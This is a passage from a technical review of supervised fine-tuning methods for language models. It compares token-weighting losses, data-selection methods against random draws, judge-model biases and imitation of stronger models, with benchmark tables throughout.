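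In a kitchen task with few good demonstrations, SFT scored 45.6. The same methods raised the score to 58.2 with quality weights and to 61.8 when importance weights were added. Plain imitation of the full set of successful demonstrations scored 62.5, so the weights mostly compensated for discarding 95% of the good data.

The language experiment used no quality scores. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples, a later version of the s1 set. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same set, importance weighting raised AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 66.7%, GPQA Diamond from 60.6% to 64.1% and MATH-500 from 94.4% to 94.8%. The AIME gain is three problems. The results are encouraging for such a small change to the loss, but the experiment doesn't test whether the weights can separate good demonstrations from bad ones.

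### Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT, does without scores and reference models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently assigns to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstrated token, and "sg" means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. This loss has the same gradient as $-\sum_t p_t$, so DFT maximises the summed probabilities of the demonstrated tokens, while SFT maximises their summed log-probabilities.

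A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. SFT pushes the demonstrated token's logit up with a force of $1-p$, while DFT pushes with $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

SFT makes the largest updates on the tokens the model considers least likely, while DFT makes the largest updates on tokens with a probability near 0.5 and very small ones on unlikely tokens. This limits the damage when a demonstration contains a slip, such as a wrong digit in a sum the model can do, but it also limits learning. Suppose a model gives "Dar es Salaam" as the capital of Tanzania and assigns the correct answer, Dodoma, a probability of 0.01. A demonstration with the right answer then produces a hundredth of the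 gradient it would under SFT, because DFT scales down unlikely tokens whether they are corrections or errors.

Wu and colleagues justify the weight by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had generated the answers itself. The model would rarely generate an unlikely demonstration, so the rewritten formula multiplies such cases by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstration. They call this factor a flaw that causes excessively large gradients, and DFT's weight cancels it. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation. But SFT never samples from the model, and its gradient with respect to a logit can't exceed 1 in magnitude. The rewriting is correct, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with SFT, so the case for DFT has to rest on experimental results.

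On mathematics, those results are strong. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a set of maths problems with worked solutions, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. They also ran Qin and Springenberg's method, for one pass over the data:

| Model | Before | SFT | Importance-weighted SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
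| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT on every model, and its margins on the Qwen models were far too large to dismiss. Its lead over importance weighting is less certain, because it lost on the largest Qwen model, and a second table in the paper lists DFT at 30.7 on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would cut its lead there to 0.4 points.

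The pattern reversed on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that DFT reinforces outputs the model was already likely to produce, and that it suits tasks the model already does well.

### Anchored SFT and a rival's measurements

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT corresponds to a particular choice of $q$ in the lower-bound framework, and that it gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever the model assigns some demonstrations a higher probability than others. However, their theorem describes a version of DFT that weights whole answers, which doesn't work in practice. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about $4\times 10^{-20}$, so training with that weight barely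 changes the model. When Wu and colleagues tried whole-answer weights, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8, against 15.9 before training and 31.6 with token weights.

Zhu, Su and colleagues are more persuasive about a weakness. DFT has a feedback loop, in which likely tokens get more weight and so become likelier still, and nothing keeps the model near its starting point. Anchored SFT adds a penalty for drifting:

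$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

The average is over positions $s$ in the text, and $\lambda$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty is large when the tuned model assigns very little probability to a token that was plausible under the original model.

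The team compared the methods on maths with Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 12.6 before training, and on medical exam questions with LLaMA-2-7B, which averaged 31.4. The averages in the table are means of the individual benchmark scores, and a few differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

| Method | Maths, 10,000 examples | Maths, 30,000 | Maths, 100,000 | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 30,000 | Medicine, 100,000 |
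|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.7 | 19.1 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| DFT | 27.4 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 38.1 |
| Anchored SFT | 28.8 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 |

These figures confirm DFT's advantage in mathematics, and they are more convincing because they come from a competing team. Ten times as many examples made no difference to DFT's maths score, so the advantage seems to come from bringing out ability the model already had rather than teaching it new mathematics.

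In medicine, training with DFT on 10,000 examples left the model worse than it started, with a score of 29.2 in one of the paper's tables and 26.0 in another. With 100,000 examples, DFT overtook SFT, so a weak training signal on unfamiliar facts can add up over enough examples. Anchoring helped most with small medical datasets. As the data grew, its score fell slightly and its lead over DFT shrank from 12.8 points to 1.9. In the team's measurements, it also used more than twice as much memory as SFT and took about a quarter more time.

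Results for importance weighting conflict. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it clearly beat SFT on three of the five maths models. Zhu, Su and colleagues found it slightly worse than SFT on medicine (33.0 against 33.4) and code (25.7 against 26.4), although it took about sixteen times as long to train. The choice of model probably explains much of the conflict, as it seems to explain DFT's mixed results. On the programming test HumanEval, DFT raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised for code, from 62.2 to 67.7, while SFT lowered it to 54.9. LLaMA-2-7B, which is weak at programming, went from 17.1 to 15.9 with DFT and to 23.2 with SFT. The training data also differed, but both results fit the view that a model's confidence is a useful guide only in areas where the model is already good.

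### Limiting the speed of change

Proximal SFT takes a gentler approach to unlikely tokens. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a device from the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They keep a recent snapshot of the model and compare each demonstrated token's current probability with its probability in the snapshot:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

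Training maximises the average of $\min(r_t,\, 1+\epsilon)$, where $r_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability at the last snapshot. Once the probability has risen by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, usually 0.28, the token contributes no gradient until the next snapshot. Just after a snapshot, an unlikely token gets the same gradient as in SFT, and the method limits only how far its probability can rise before the next one. A token at 0.01 could reach 0.5 after about sixteen snapshots if it rose by the full 28% each time. The method therefore slows the learning of unfamiliar material, whereas DFT nearly prevents it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares training objectives, lists the method alongside importance-weighted SFT.

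The team fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical reasoning examples. "Other tests" is the average of seven benchmarks outside mathematics, including IFEval.

| Model and training | Maths | Other tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Proximal SFT after an SFT warm-up | 48.2 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
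| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after an SFT warm-up | 38.4 | 53.5 | 33.1 |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower in mathematics but kept most of the instruction-following ability that was lost under SFT. For Qwen, nearly all of the benefit was on IFEval. Without that test, proximal SFT leads SFT by only 0.8 points for Qwen, but still by 4.2 for Llama. In the warm-up version, even a short phase of ordinary SFT was enough to lose the protection, which shows that it depends on starting early.

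After the same reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had started with Proximal SFT also led by 0.9 points in mathematics and 4.2 points on the other tests. Developers who plan a further training stage therefore have a good reason to consider Proximal SFT, even if its results are slightly worse at first.

### What confidence weights do with bad demonstrations

None of these token-weighting results came from a dataset like ShareGPT, which is known to mix better and worse answers. Zhu, Xie and colleagues used maths reasoning examples and, in a chat experiment, only the preferred answer from each preference pair. For their programming tests, Wu and colleagues used the highest-rated answer to each prompt. In another experiment, they sampled four answers per maths question from the model itself and trained on those that an automatic check had marked correct. The medical examples in the Anchored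 SFT paper are exam questions with answer keys. NuminaMath-CoT is probably less clean, since Wu and colleagues describe another maths dataset as better in quality, but their main comparison doesn't separate good solutions from bad.

Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT can cope with noise. They cite work on imitation learning by Sasaki and Yamashina (2020), which avoids fitting actions that are hard to model because these are more likely to be mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' own data, however, the tokens that DFT left unlearned were mostly harmless. Those with the lowest probabilities after training were generally punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". This suggests that part of DFT's benefit comes from not copying the demonstrators' phrasing, which would help even if every solution were correct.

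Whether DFT would protect a model from bad answers depends on how common they are. In the earlier example, a question has nine identical bad answers and one good one. If each answer is a single token, SFT settles at a probability of 0.1 for the good answer. DFT maximises $0.1q + 0.9(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's probability of giving the good answer. This is greatest at $q = 0$, so the model learns to give the bad answer every time. With nine good answers and one bad one, it would learn to give the good answer every time, while SFT would still err in one sample out of ten. Because DFT amplifies the majority, it helps when a dataset is mostly sound with scattered slips and does harm when the same mistake is common. Misconceptions are a particular problem because a base model trained on many repetitions of them already assigns them high probability, so DFT gives more weight to the demonstrations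 that repeat them.

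## The case for breadth, and whether quality can be measured

Filters, labels and weights all depend on judging which examples are better. Supporters of breadth doubt that these judgements are reliable enough to be worth making, and would rather put the effort into covering everything users might ask.

Advocates of breadth mainly argue that an example's value depends on the rest of the dataset. A good algebra solution adds a lot to a dataset that has none and almost nothing to one that has ten thousand, but a method that scores examples one at a time gives it the same score in both cases. Selecting the highest-scoring examples can therefore fill a dataset with near-copies of whatever the method scores highly.

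A random draw avoids this problem without extra work. If a type of request makes up a share $p$ of a large pool, the probability that a draw of $n$ examples misses it entirely is about $(1-p)^n$. For a draw of 10,000 and a type that makes up one example in a thousand, that probability is about 0.00005, and the draw will contain ten such examples on average. Ten may be enough to help substantially, given that 30 conversations greatly improved LIMA's performance in live chats. But a random draw also contains roughly the same share of wrong answers as the pool, so the case for breadth depends on whether scoring loses more in coverage than it gains in quality.

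### Six methods against five random draws

Early selection methods were mostly shown to work on small pools such as Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six of them on two larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 is a compilation of more than a million mostly machine-generated examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has more than 440,000 conversations. The team used each method to select 10,000 examples from each pool, then fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on each selection and on five random draws of the same size.

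The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, maths, programming, factual knowledge and instruction following.

| Selection | What it favours | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | nothing | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, range | nothing | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | examples that affect the model much as a reference set does | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
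| IFD | answers that the prompt does little to predict | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | examples that the model itself rates highly | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | text that the model finds unlikely | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | examples unlike those already chosen | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | sets of text with little repetition | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
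| Whole pool | nothing | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

No method beat the average random draw in all four columns. The team also reports that no method was significantly better than random, but its significance test was weak because it pooled scores from different benchmarks. Those scores ranged from about 30 to above 80, so the spread would have hidden a real gain of one or two points.

DiverseEvol and ZIP, which aim for variety, beat the average random draw in six of eight comparisons. The other four methods, which the team classes as measures of quality, did so in three of sixteen, and some of their failures were severe. Cross-entropy, one of these four, tended to select simple instructions with long responses. Qwen2 scored 72.4 on GSM8K before fine-tuning and about 82 or 83 after fine-tuning on a random draw from OpenHermes, but only 55.0 after fine-tuning on the examples cross-entropy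 selected.

Xia and colleagues then sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the best-scoring ones from each cluster. This raised the average in six of eight cases, by as much as 4.9 points for cross-entropy. Selecting from every cluster recovered much of what had been lost by selecting on scores alone, but none of the eight results reached the average random draw.

The team concludes that diversity matters more than quality in SFT. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the "quality" scores measure things like surprise and influence, and the team did not check whether the chosen answers were right. They also left out methods that use a stronger outside model as a judge, because of the cost. LESS had an unusually hard test, since it is meant to find data for a particular task and its reference set here was a random sample of the pool.

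Random draws from the same pool produced averages up to 2.4 points apart, so a gain of a point or two over a single random subset in a data selection paper could easily be luck. Training on the whole pool beat the average draw of 10,000 in every column, by 1.2 to 4.2 points.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) did include outside judges in *Chasing Random*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on selections of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from four datasets, which ranged from 15,000 to 196,000 examples. They used four selection methods: AlpaGasus (which relies on ratings from GPT-3.5), Deita, IFD, and taking the longest answers.

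Only Deita beat random selection consistently on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as more examples were selected. Because Deita combines a quality score with a rule against repetition, its success fits the case for breadth about as well as the case for quality. The other methods' rankings were unstable. On the Dolly dataset, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who relied on the smaller trial would have chosen the worst method for the larger run.

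The benchmarks also gave conflicting results. At the largest budget, selections with higher win rates on AlpacaEval tended to have lower accuracy on IFEval, although both are supposed to measure instruction following. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, training on all the data beat every selection, including the random ones.

Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring the largest dataset with IFD cost $427, while training on all of it cost $216. Scoring with Deita cost less than full training on that dataset, at $130, but more than full training on each of the three smaller ones. Rating with GPT-3.5 always cost less than full training.

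One of their results counts against choosing examples at random. Models trained on random samples of the examples that none of the methods had picked did worse than the other models in most tests, so the methods must between them have been finding something useful. That may have been only length, since one method had already taken the longest answers.

### Selection from millions of examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They pooled the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open chat model from 2023, at their full original size and removed only exact duplicates. This left 5.8 million examples, most of them from FLAN and Open Orca. They selected data for Llama 2 7B from this pool and from a 200,000-example sample of it.

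The results below are averages over seven tests, including MMLU, GSM8K, a programming test, SQuAD (reading comprehension) and AlpacaEval. For the selections of 10,000, the team chose data and trained a model separately for each test, but for the selection of 326,000 it trained a single model for all seven. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from each source until the smaller ones run out.

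| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity (least expected text) | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too costly | too costly |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
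| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture | – | – | 49.5 |

The perplexity methods and IFD scored below balanced random selection in every column, and they did worse when the 10,000 examples came from a larger pool. This is probably because a larger pool contains more unusual examples with extreme scores, so methods that look for extremes select more of them.

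IFD's results at 326,000 examples also help to explain why such methods looked good in earlier papers, since a team that tested only chat would have judged IFD a success. It scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for balanced random selection, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9.

### How RDS+ works

RDS+ is the one method that clearly beat random selection at every size. It is a version of representation-based data selection, which looks for training examples that resemble the tasks a developer cares about. The developer first supplies some tens or hundreds of sample tasks with answers, called queries. The base model then reads every query and every example in the pool. For each one, the software takes the model's last-layer activations $h_t$, one vector per token, and averages them with weights $w_t$ that depend on a token's position:

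$$r(d) = \sum_t w_t\, h_t(d), \qquad S(v,d) = \frac{r(v)\cdot r(d)}{\|r(v)\|\,\|r(d)\|}$$

$S(v,d)$ is the cosine similarity between query $v$ and example $d$. It is close to 1 when the model represents the two texts similarly.

The method then goes through the queries in order, selecting for each the most similar pool example still available, and repeats this until the budget runs out. When a single dataset has to serve several tasks, an example's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, and the method cycles through the tasks instead of the queries. With seven tasks and a budget of 326,000 examples, each task gets roughly 47,000, however rare its kind of data is in the pool.

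None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. A fluent but wrong solution to a maths problem would probably score about as well as a right one. The success of RDS+ is therefore better evidence for choosing relevant data and spreading it across tasks than for measuring quality. At 326,000 examples, more than half of its average gain over balanced random selection came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 21.8 to 35.2.

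The queries also came from the same distributions as the tests, an advantage that random selection lacked. Ivison and colleagues checked how much this mattered by using outside queries. With queries from WildChat, the average fell to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection, but with queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, it was 50.4. They took the second result as a sign that high-quality queries generalise well. But with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, Arena Hard queries gave an average of 67.3, against 74.7 for balanced random selection. They scored higher than random selection on AlpacaEval (84.5 against 72.4) but lower on SQuAD (66.3 against 87.4). The selected data were better for chat but worse for short factual answers, so no single quality score could have ranked them correctly for both.

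The computation RDS+ requires is justified only for large selections. By the team's rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it. If examples are of similar length, reading the pool of 5.8 million once takes about as much computation as training for two passes on 970,000 examples, which is hard to justify for a selection of 10,000. For a selection of 326,000, reading and training together take about 22% as much computation as training on the whole pool, and RDS+ scored almost the same as the whole pool's 50.8. With more than a million selected examples, RDS+ did better than the whole pool.

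### Curated mixtures

Developers of open models generally decide which datasets to include and how much to take from each, and filter individual examples more lightly. Balanced random selection is a crude version of this approach. In the 326,000-example experiment, it beat unbalanced selection by three points without scoring individual examples.

Tülu 3's released SFT mixture has 939,000 examples. Ivison and colleagues compared it with other selections of the same size from the full versions of its source datasets. The official Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 73.3 on their seven tests. Models trained on random selections averaged 74.6 (unbalanced) and 74.7 (balanced), and the model trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 76.1.

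The comparison suggests that once developers have chosen good sources, deciding how much to take from each may add little to general capability. It doesn't show that the Tülu 3 team's work was unnecessary, because the random draws came from datasets that the team had already picked out as good. A random draw from the open web would be very different. The seven tests also don't cover safety, which some of the data in such mixtures is there to improve.

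Newer mixtures such as K2-V2's are larger still, and even ZGCM-1's strictest filter kept more examples than Tülu 3's whole mixture.

### Is a longer answer a better one?

Length is the easiest candidate quality score to compute. Xia and colleagues got their best results for Llama 3 by choosing examples by length within each cluster. The average was 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, well above every random draw. But 10,000 long examples contain more text than 10,000 random ones, so the gain may have come from more training.

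Necula and colleagues compared four simple measures using groups of examples with about the same number of tokens, which controls for this. The measures were the ratio of answer length to prompt length, total length, how rare the answer's words are, and how close the prompt and answer are in meaning. Over 48 training runs, with two base models and two datasets, models trained on the top group by length ratio predicted held-out answers better than models trained on the other groups, and the gap was wider than for any other measure.

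They also investigated why closeness in meaning had looked promising. In the Natural Instructions dataset, 48.7% of the examples with a high length ratio were also in the group with the closest meaning, which did well. In FLAN, 49.2% were in the middle group, which did best. When the team removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest again, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the closest meaning, however, hardly changed the results for length ratio. This is good evidence that closeness in meaning, the more sophisticated measure, had worked partly because of length. The same check would be worth running on other quality scores.

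It's less clear that the ratio measures quality. The token budget covers prompts as well as answers, but a model learns mainly from predicting the answers. In Natural Instructions, the median prompt in the top group was about 135 tokens and the median answer was 9, compared with about 163 and 1 in the other groups. For the same budget, the top group's model may have had around ten times as many answer tokens to learn from. Necula and colleagues similarly attribute the benefit to "answer-dense supervision". A high ratio may simply mean that more of the budget goes to answers.

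The answers are also very short. In FLAN, the median length was 24.5 tokens in the top group and 3 in the others, whereas ShareGPT's answers average 348. A measure's preference for a paragraph over a one-word label doesn't help a developer choose between two long chat replies. Besides the single seed and the overlapping judge scores, the experiment used only a tenth of each training set, and the judge model graded answers to 100 prompts at a time. The ranking of the measures therefore depends mostly on how well the models predicted reference answers, not on how good their own answers were.

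### Difficulty and usefulness

Several selection methods assume that a model gains most from examples it finds hard. IFD, short for instruction-following difficulty, compares how surprising an answer is with and without its prompt:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(y\mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. If an answer has a perplexity of 10 on its own and 4 after the prompt, its IFD is 4/10, or 0.4. A value near 1 means that the prompt hardly helped the model predict the answer, which is supposed to indicate a hard instruction. But a broken example, such as an answer pasted in from an unrelated conversation, would also score about 1, because its prompt wouldn't help either.

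Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured usefulness more directly. They put a candidate example $a$ in front of a related problem $b$ and recorded how much easier the problem became:

$$\mathrm{ICI}_{a\to b} = \mathrm{IFD}(y_b\mid x_b) - \mathrm{IFD}(y_b\mid a, x_b)$$

They repeated this with five varied problems per candidate, giving more weight to those less similar to it.

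Difficulty correlated positively with this kind of usefulness, although the paper's abstract says the correlation is negative. The rank correlations were 0.39 on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and 0.26 on WizardLM's data. The hardest tenth of examples and the most useful tenth shared only 10.1% of their members on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, compared with about 10% for two unrelated lists. Harder examples were thus somewhat more useful overall, but picking the very hardest was little better than picking at random for finding the most useful ones.

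Selecting training data by usefulness gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did better on most benchmarks when trained on a tenth of the data than on all of it. On IFEval, however, training on the full dataset beat every method's 10% selection, for both models and both datasets. Llama trained on Alpaca-GPT4, for example, scored 48.8 with the full data and 42.4 with the best selection. Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on coverage than on quality. That may be right, but each model went through its data three times, so the full-data models also had ten times as much training.

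The paper's main experiments have no random baseline, so it is hard to know how much the selection itself contributed. A separate test on medical questions and answers does include one, and selection clearly beat it. With 30% of the data, Llama averaged 50.3 on three medical exams after selection by usefulness and 35.8 after random selection. Mistral averaged 42.2 and 35.4. Llama's 14.5-point gap is wider than the best average lead of RDS+ over balanced random selection, which was 9.4 points, but Mistral's 6.8-point gap is narrower. Coverage may matter less when a whole dataset is about one subject, so a score may help more. But the paper doesn't give the models' scores before fine-tuning, so the selected data may have taught them medicine or may only have harmed their performance less than the random data did.

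### What judge models reward

A judge model at least scores the answer itself. But judges tend to score long answers higher, so AlpacaEval has a second win rate that corrects for length. Diddee and Ippolito cite evidence that judges also recognise their own text and score it higher.

Correcting for length can change which training set looks better. When Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama on WizardLM's data, the uncorrected win rate was 6.0% for the full dataset and 6.3% for a tenth of it chosen by IFD. After the correction, the full dataset led 14.8% to 12.8%. The smaller set's apparent advantage seems to have come from longer answers.

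Judges' bias toward their own style is harder to correct for. Ivison and colleagues note that AlpacaEval scores improve with training on data derived from GPT models, which raises the same doubt as OpenChat's results with GPT-4 as the judge. The problem is worst when the same judge selects the training data and grades the result, because its biases then affect both steps.

### The same data for different models

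The usefulness of a quality score also depends on the model being trained. Selecting data by length rather than at random raised Llama 3's average by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, while Qwen2's average rose by 0.1 points on OpenHermes and fell by 0.6 on WildChat. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. This is a guess based on only two models, but the data were the same for both, so the difference must have come from the models and how they responded to training.

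Choosing a teacher model is similarly difficult, because a model's own benchmark scores are not a safe measure of how useful its answers will be as demonstrations. Olmo 3 reports that training a smaller model on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its scores on every test. The experiment covered only one teacher and one student, so it can't establish a rule for matching them.

Relevance seems to transfer between models more easily. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ still worked well when a smaller model, even one from another family, selected the data. This makes sense if different models largely represent the same texts as similar, even when they have different weaknesses.

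### Adding worse answers

If a score measures quality, performance should change predictably as a developer adds lower-ranked examples to the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on maths and science problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote answers to the training questions of GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, and DeepSeek-V3 graded them on five aspects, including logic and factual accuracy. The team trained small classifiers on a balanced subset of the grades to predict whether a grade was high or low from the internal activations of Qwen3 1.7B. Each answer got one point for every aspect the classifiers rated high. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the top 10% of answers, the top 20%, and so on.

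Performance rose at first, fell as lower-scored answers were added, and recovered as the set grew larger. Selection by the small classifiers worked about as well as selection by DeepSeek-V3, and both generally beat random selection. Like the medical data, these pools were narrow, and all the answers came from one model. In such pools, a score that detects faulty reasoning can help without reducing variety much.

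The team reads the curve as evidence that quality matters most when data are scarce and that quantity can matter more as the dataset grows. But the recovery may instead reflect longer training, because the student went through every set eight times and so received ten times as many updates from the full set as from the top tenth. A small dip on GPQA could also be noise, since its test set has only 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about three points.

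The share of poor answers also differed greatly between the three pools. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's grades imply that at least half of the answers were rated high on all five aspects, so the first half of a ranking by those grades would all be tied. Lower-scored answers therefore couldn't explain a fall in performance within that half. On GPQA, 900 of 993 answers had a low grade for factual accuracy, so nearly every answer after the first tenth of the ranking had at least one serious fault.

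Other experiments have produced curves of different shapes. In Han and Huang's tests with a judge model, Llama's performance peaked at 15% of Alpaca-GPT4, slipped a little at 20%, and was lower still with the full dataset. On IFEval, the full dataset did best. With RDS+, training on a selected 6% of the pool worked as well as training on all of it, and selecting more than a million examples worked better. The point at which weaker data start to hurt or help evidently depends on the pool, the score and the test, so a developer can't rely on a cut-off from another experiment and would need to plot their own curve, with random subsets for comparison and the same amount of training at every size.

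## Whether a model can outperform its demonstrators

Keeping weak demonstrations is easiest to justify if a model can outperform whoever wrote them. The best-known early evidence suggested that imitators struggle even to match their demonstrators. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that they copied its style much better than its knowledge.

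### Imitating ChatGPT

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. The data consisted of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations and ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and from Discord. Around 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

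Benchmark scores didn't support this verdict. On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, fine-tuning on the chat data didn't improve the base models, however much data the team used. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B fell from 20 to 15 after fine-tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31.

The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely inaccurate.

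Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, and training on these raised the two models' scores to 27 and 22. Six thousand pairs can hardly have covered the facts in the test, so the training probably taught the models to give what they already knew in the short form the test requires. The test accepts only exact matches, so part of the drop after training on chat data may also reflect wordier answers rather than lost knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

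Gudibande and colleagues' finding on problem-solving has not held up. The s1 model's AIME score nearly doubled after SFT on 1,000 examples of Gemini's reasoning. In *Olmo 3*'s evaluations, OpenThinker3 7B, whose developers added only SFT to an existing instruction-tuned model, scored 67.7% on AIME 2024 and 94.5% on MATH. But these gains still depend on what the data cover. After its own SFT stage, Olmo 3 Think 7B scored about the same on MATH (94.4%) but much higher than OpenThinker3 on IFEval (77.9 vs. 51.7) and AlpacaEval (43.9 vs. 24.0). The newer demonstrations also spell out the reasoning, and the base models are much stronger, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended.

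It is less clear whether distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) transfers knowledge. The Olmo team thinks distillation from Qwen's largest model is the main reason the Qwen 3 models outperform Olmo 3 on knowledge tasks. Qwen 3 8B does lead Olmo 3 Think 7B by 85.4 to 77.8 on MMLU, but by only 24.3 to 23.7 on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

### When errors cancel out

A model that learns from a stronger model can improve a great deal without overtaking it. To outperform its sources, a model needs a way to separate their good answers from their mistakes, and the method used to choose its output can sometimes do this.

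Suppose demonstrators answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over four wrong answers. A perfectly fitted model assigns probability 0.6 to the right answer and 0.1 to each wrong one. Sampling from the model is no more accurate than asking a demonstrator, but greedy decoding always picks the right answer. If 60% of the demonstrators instead share one mistake and the other 40% are right, greedy decoding is always wrong.

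| Demonstrations | Correct at temperature 1 | Correct at temperature 0.5 | Correct with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, errors scattered | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |

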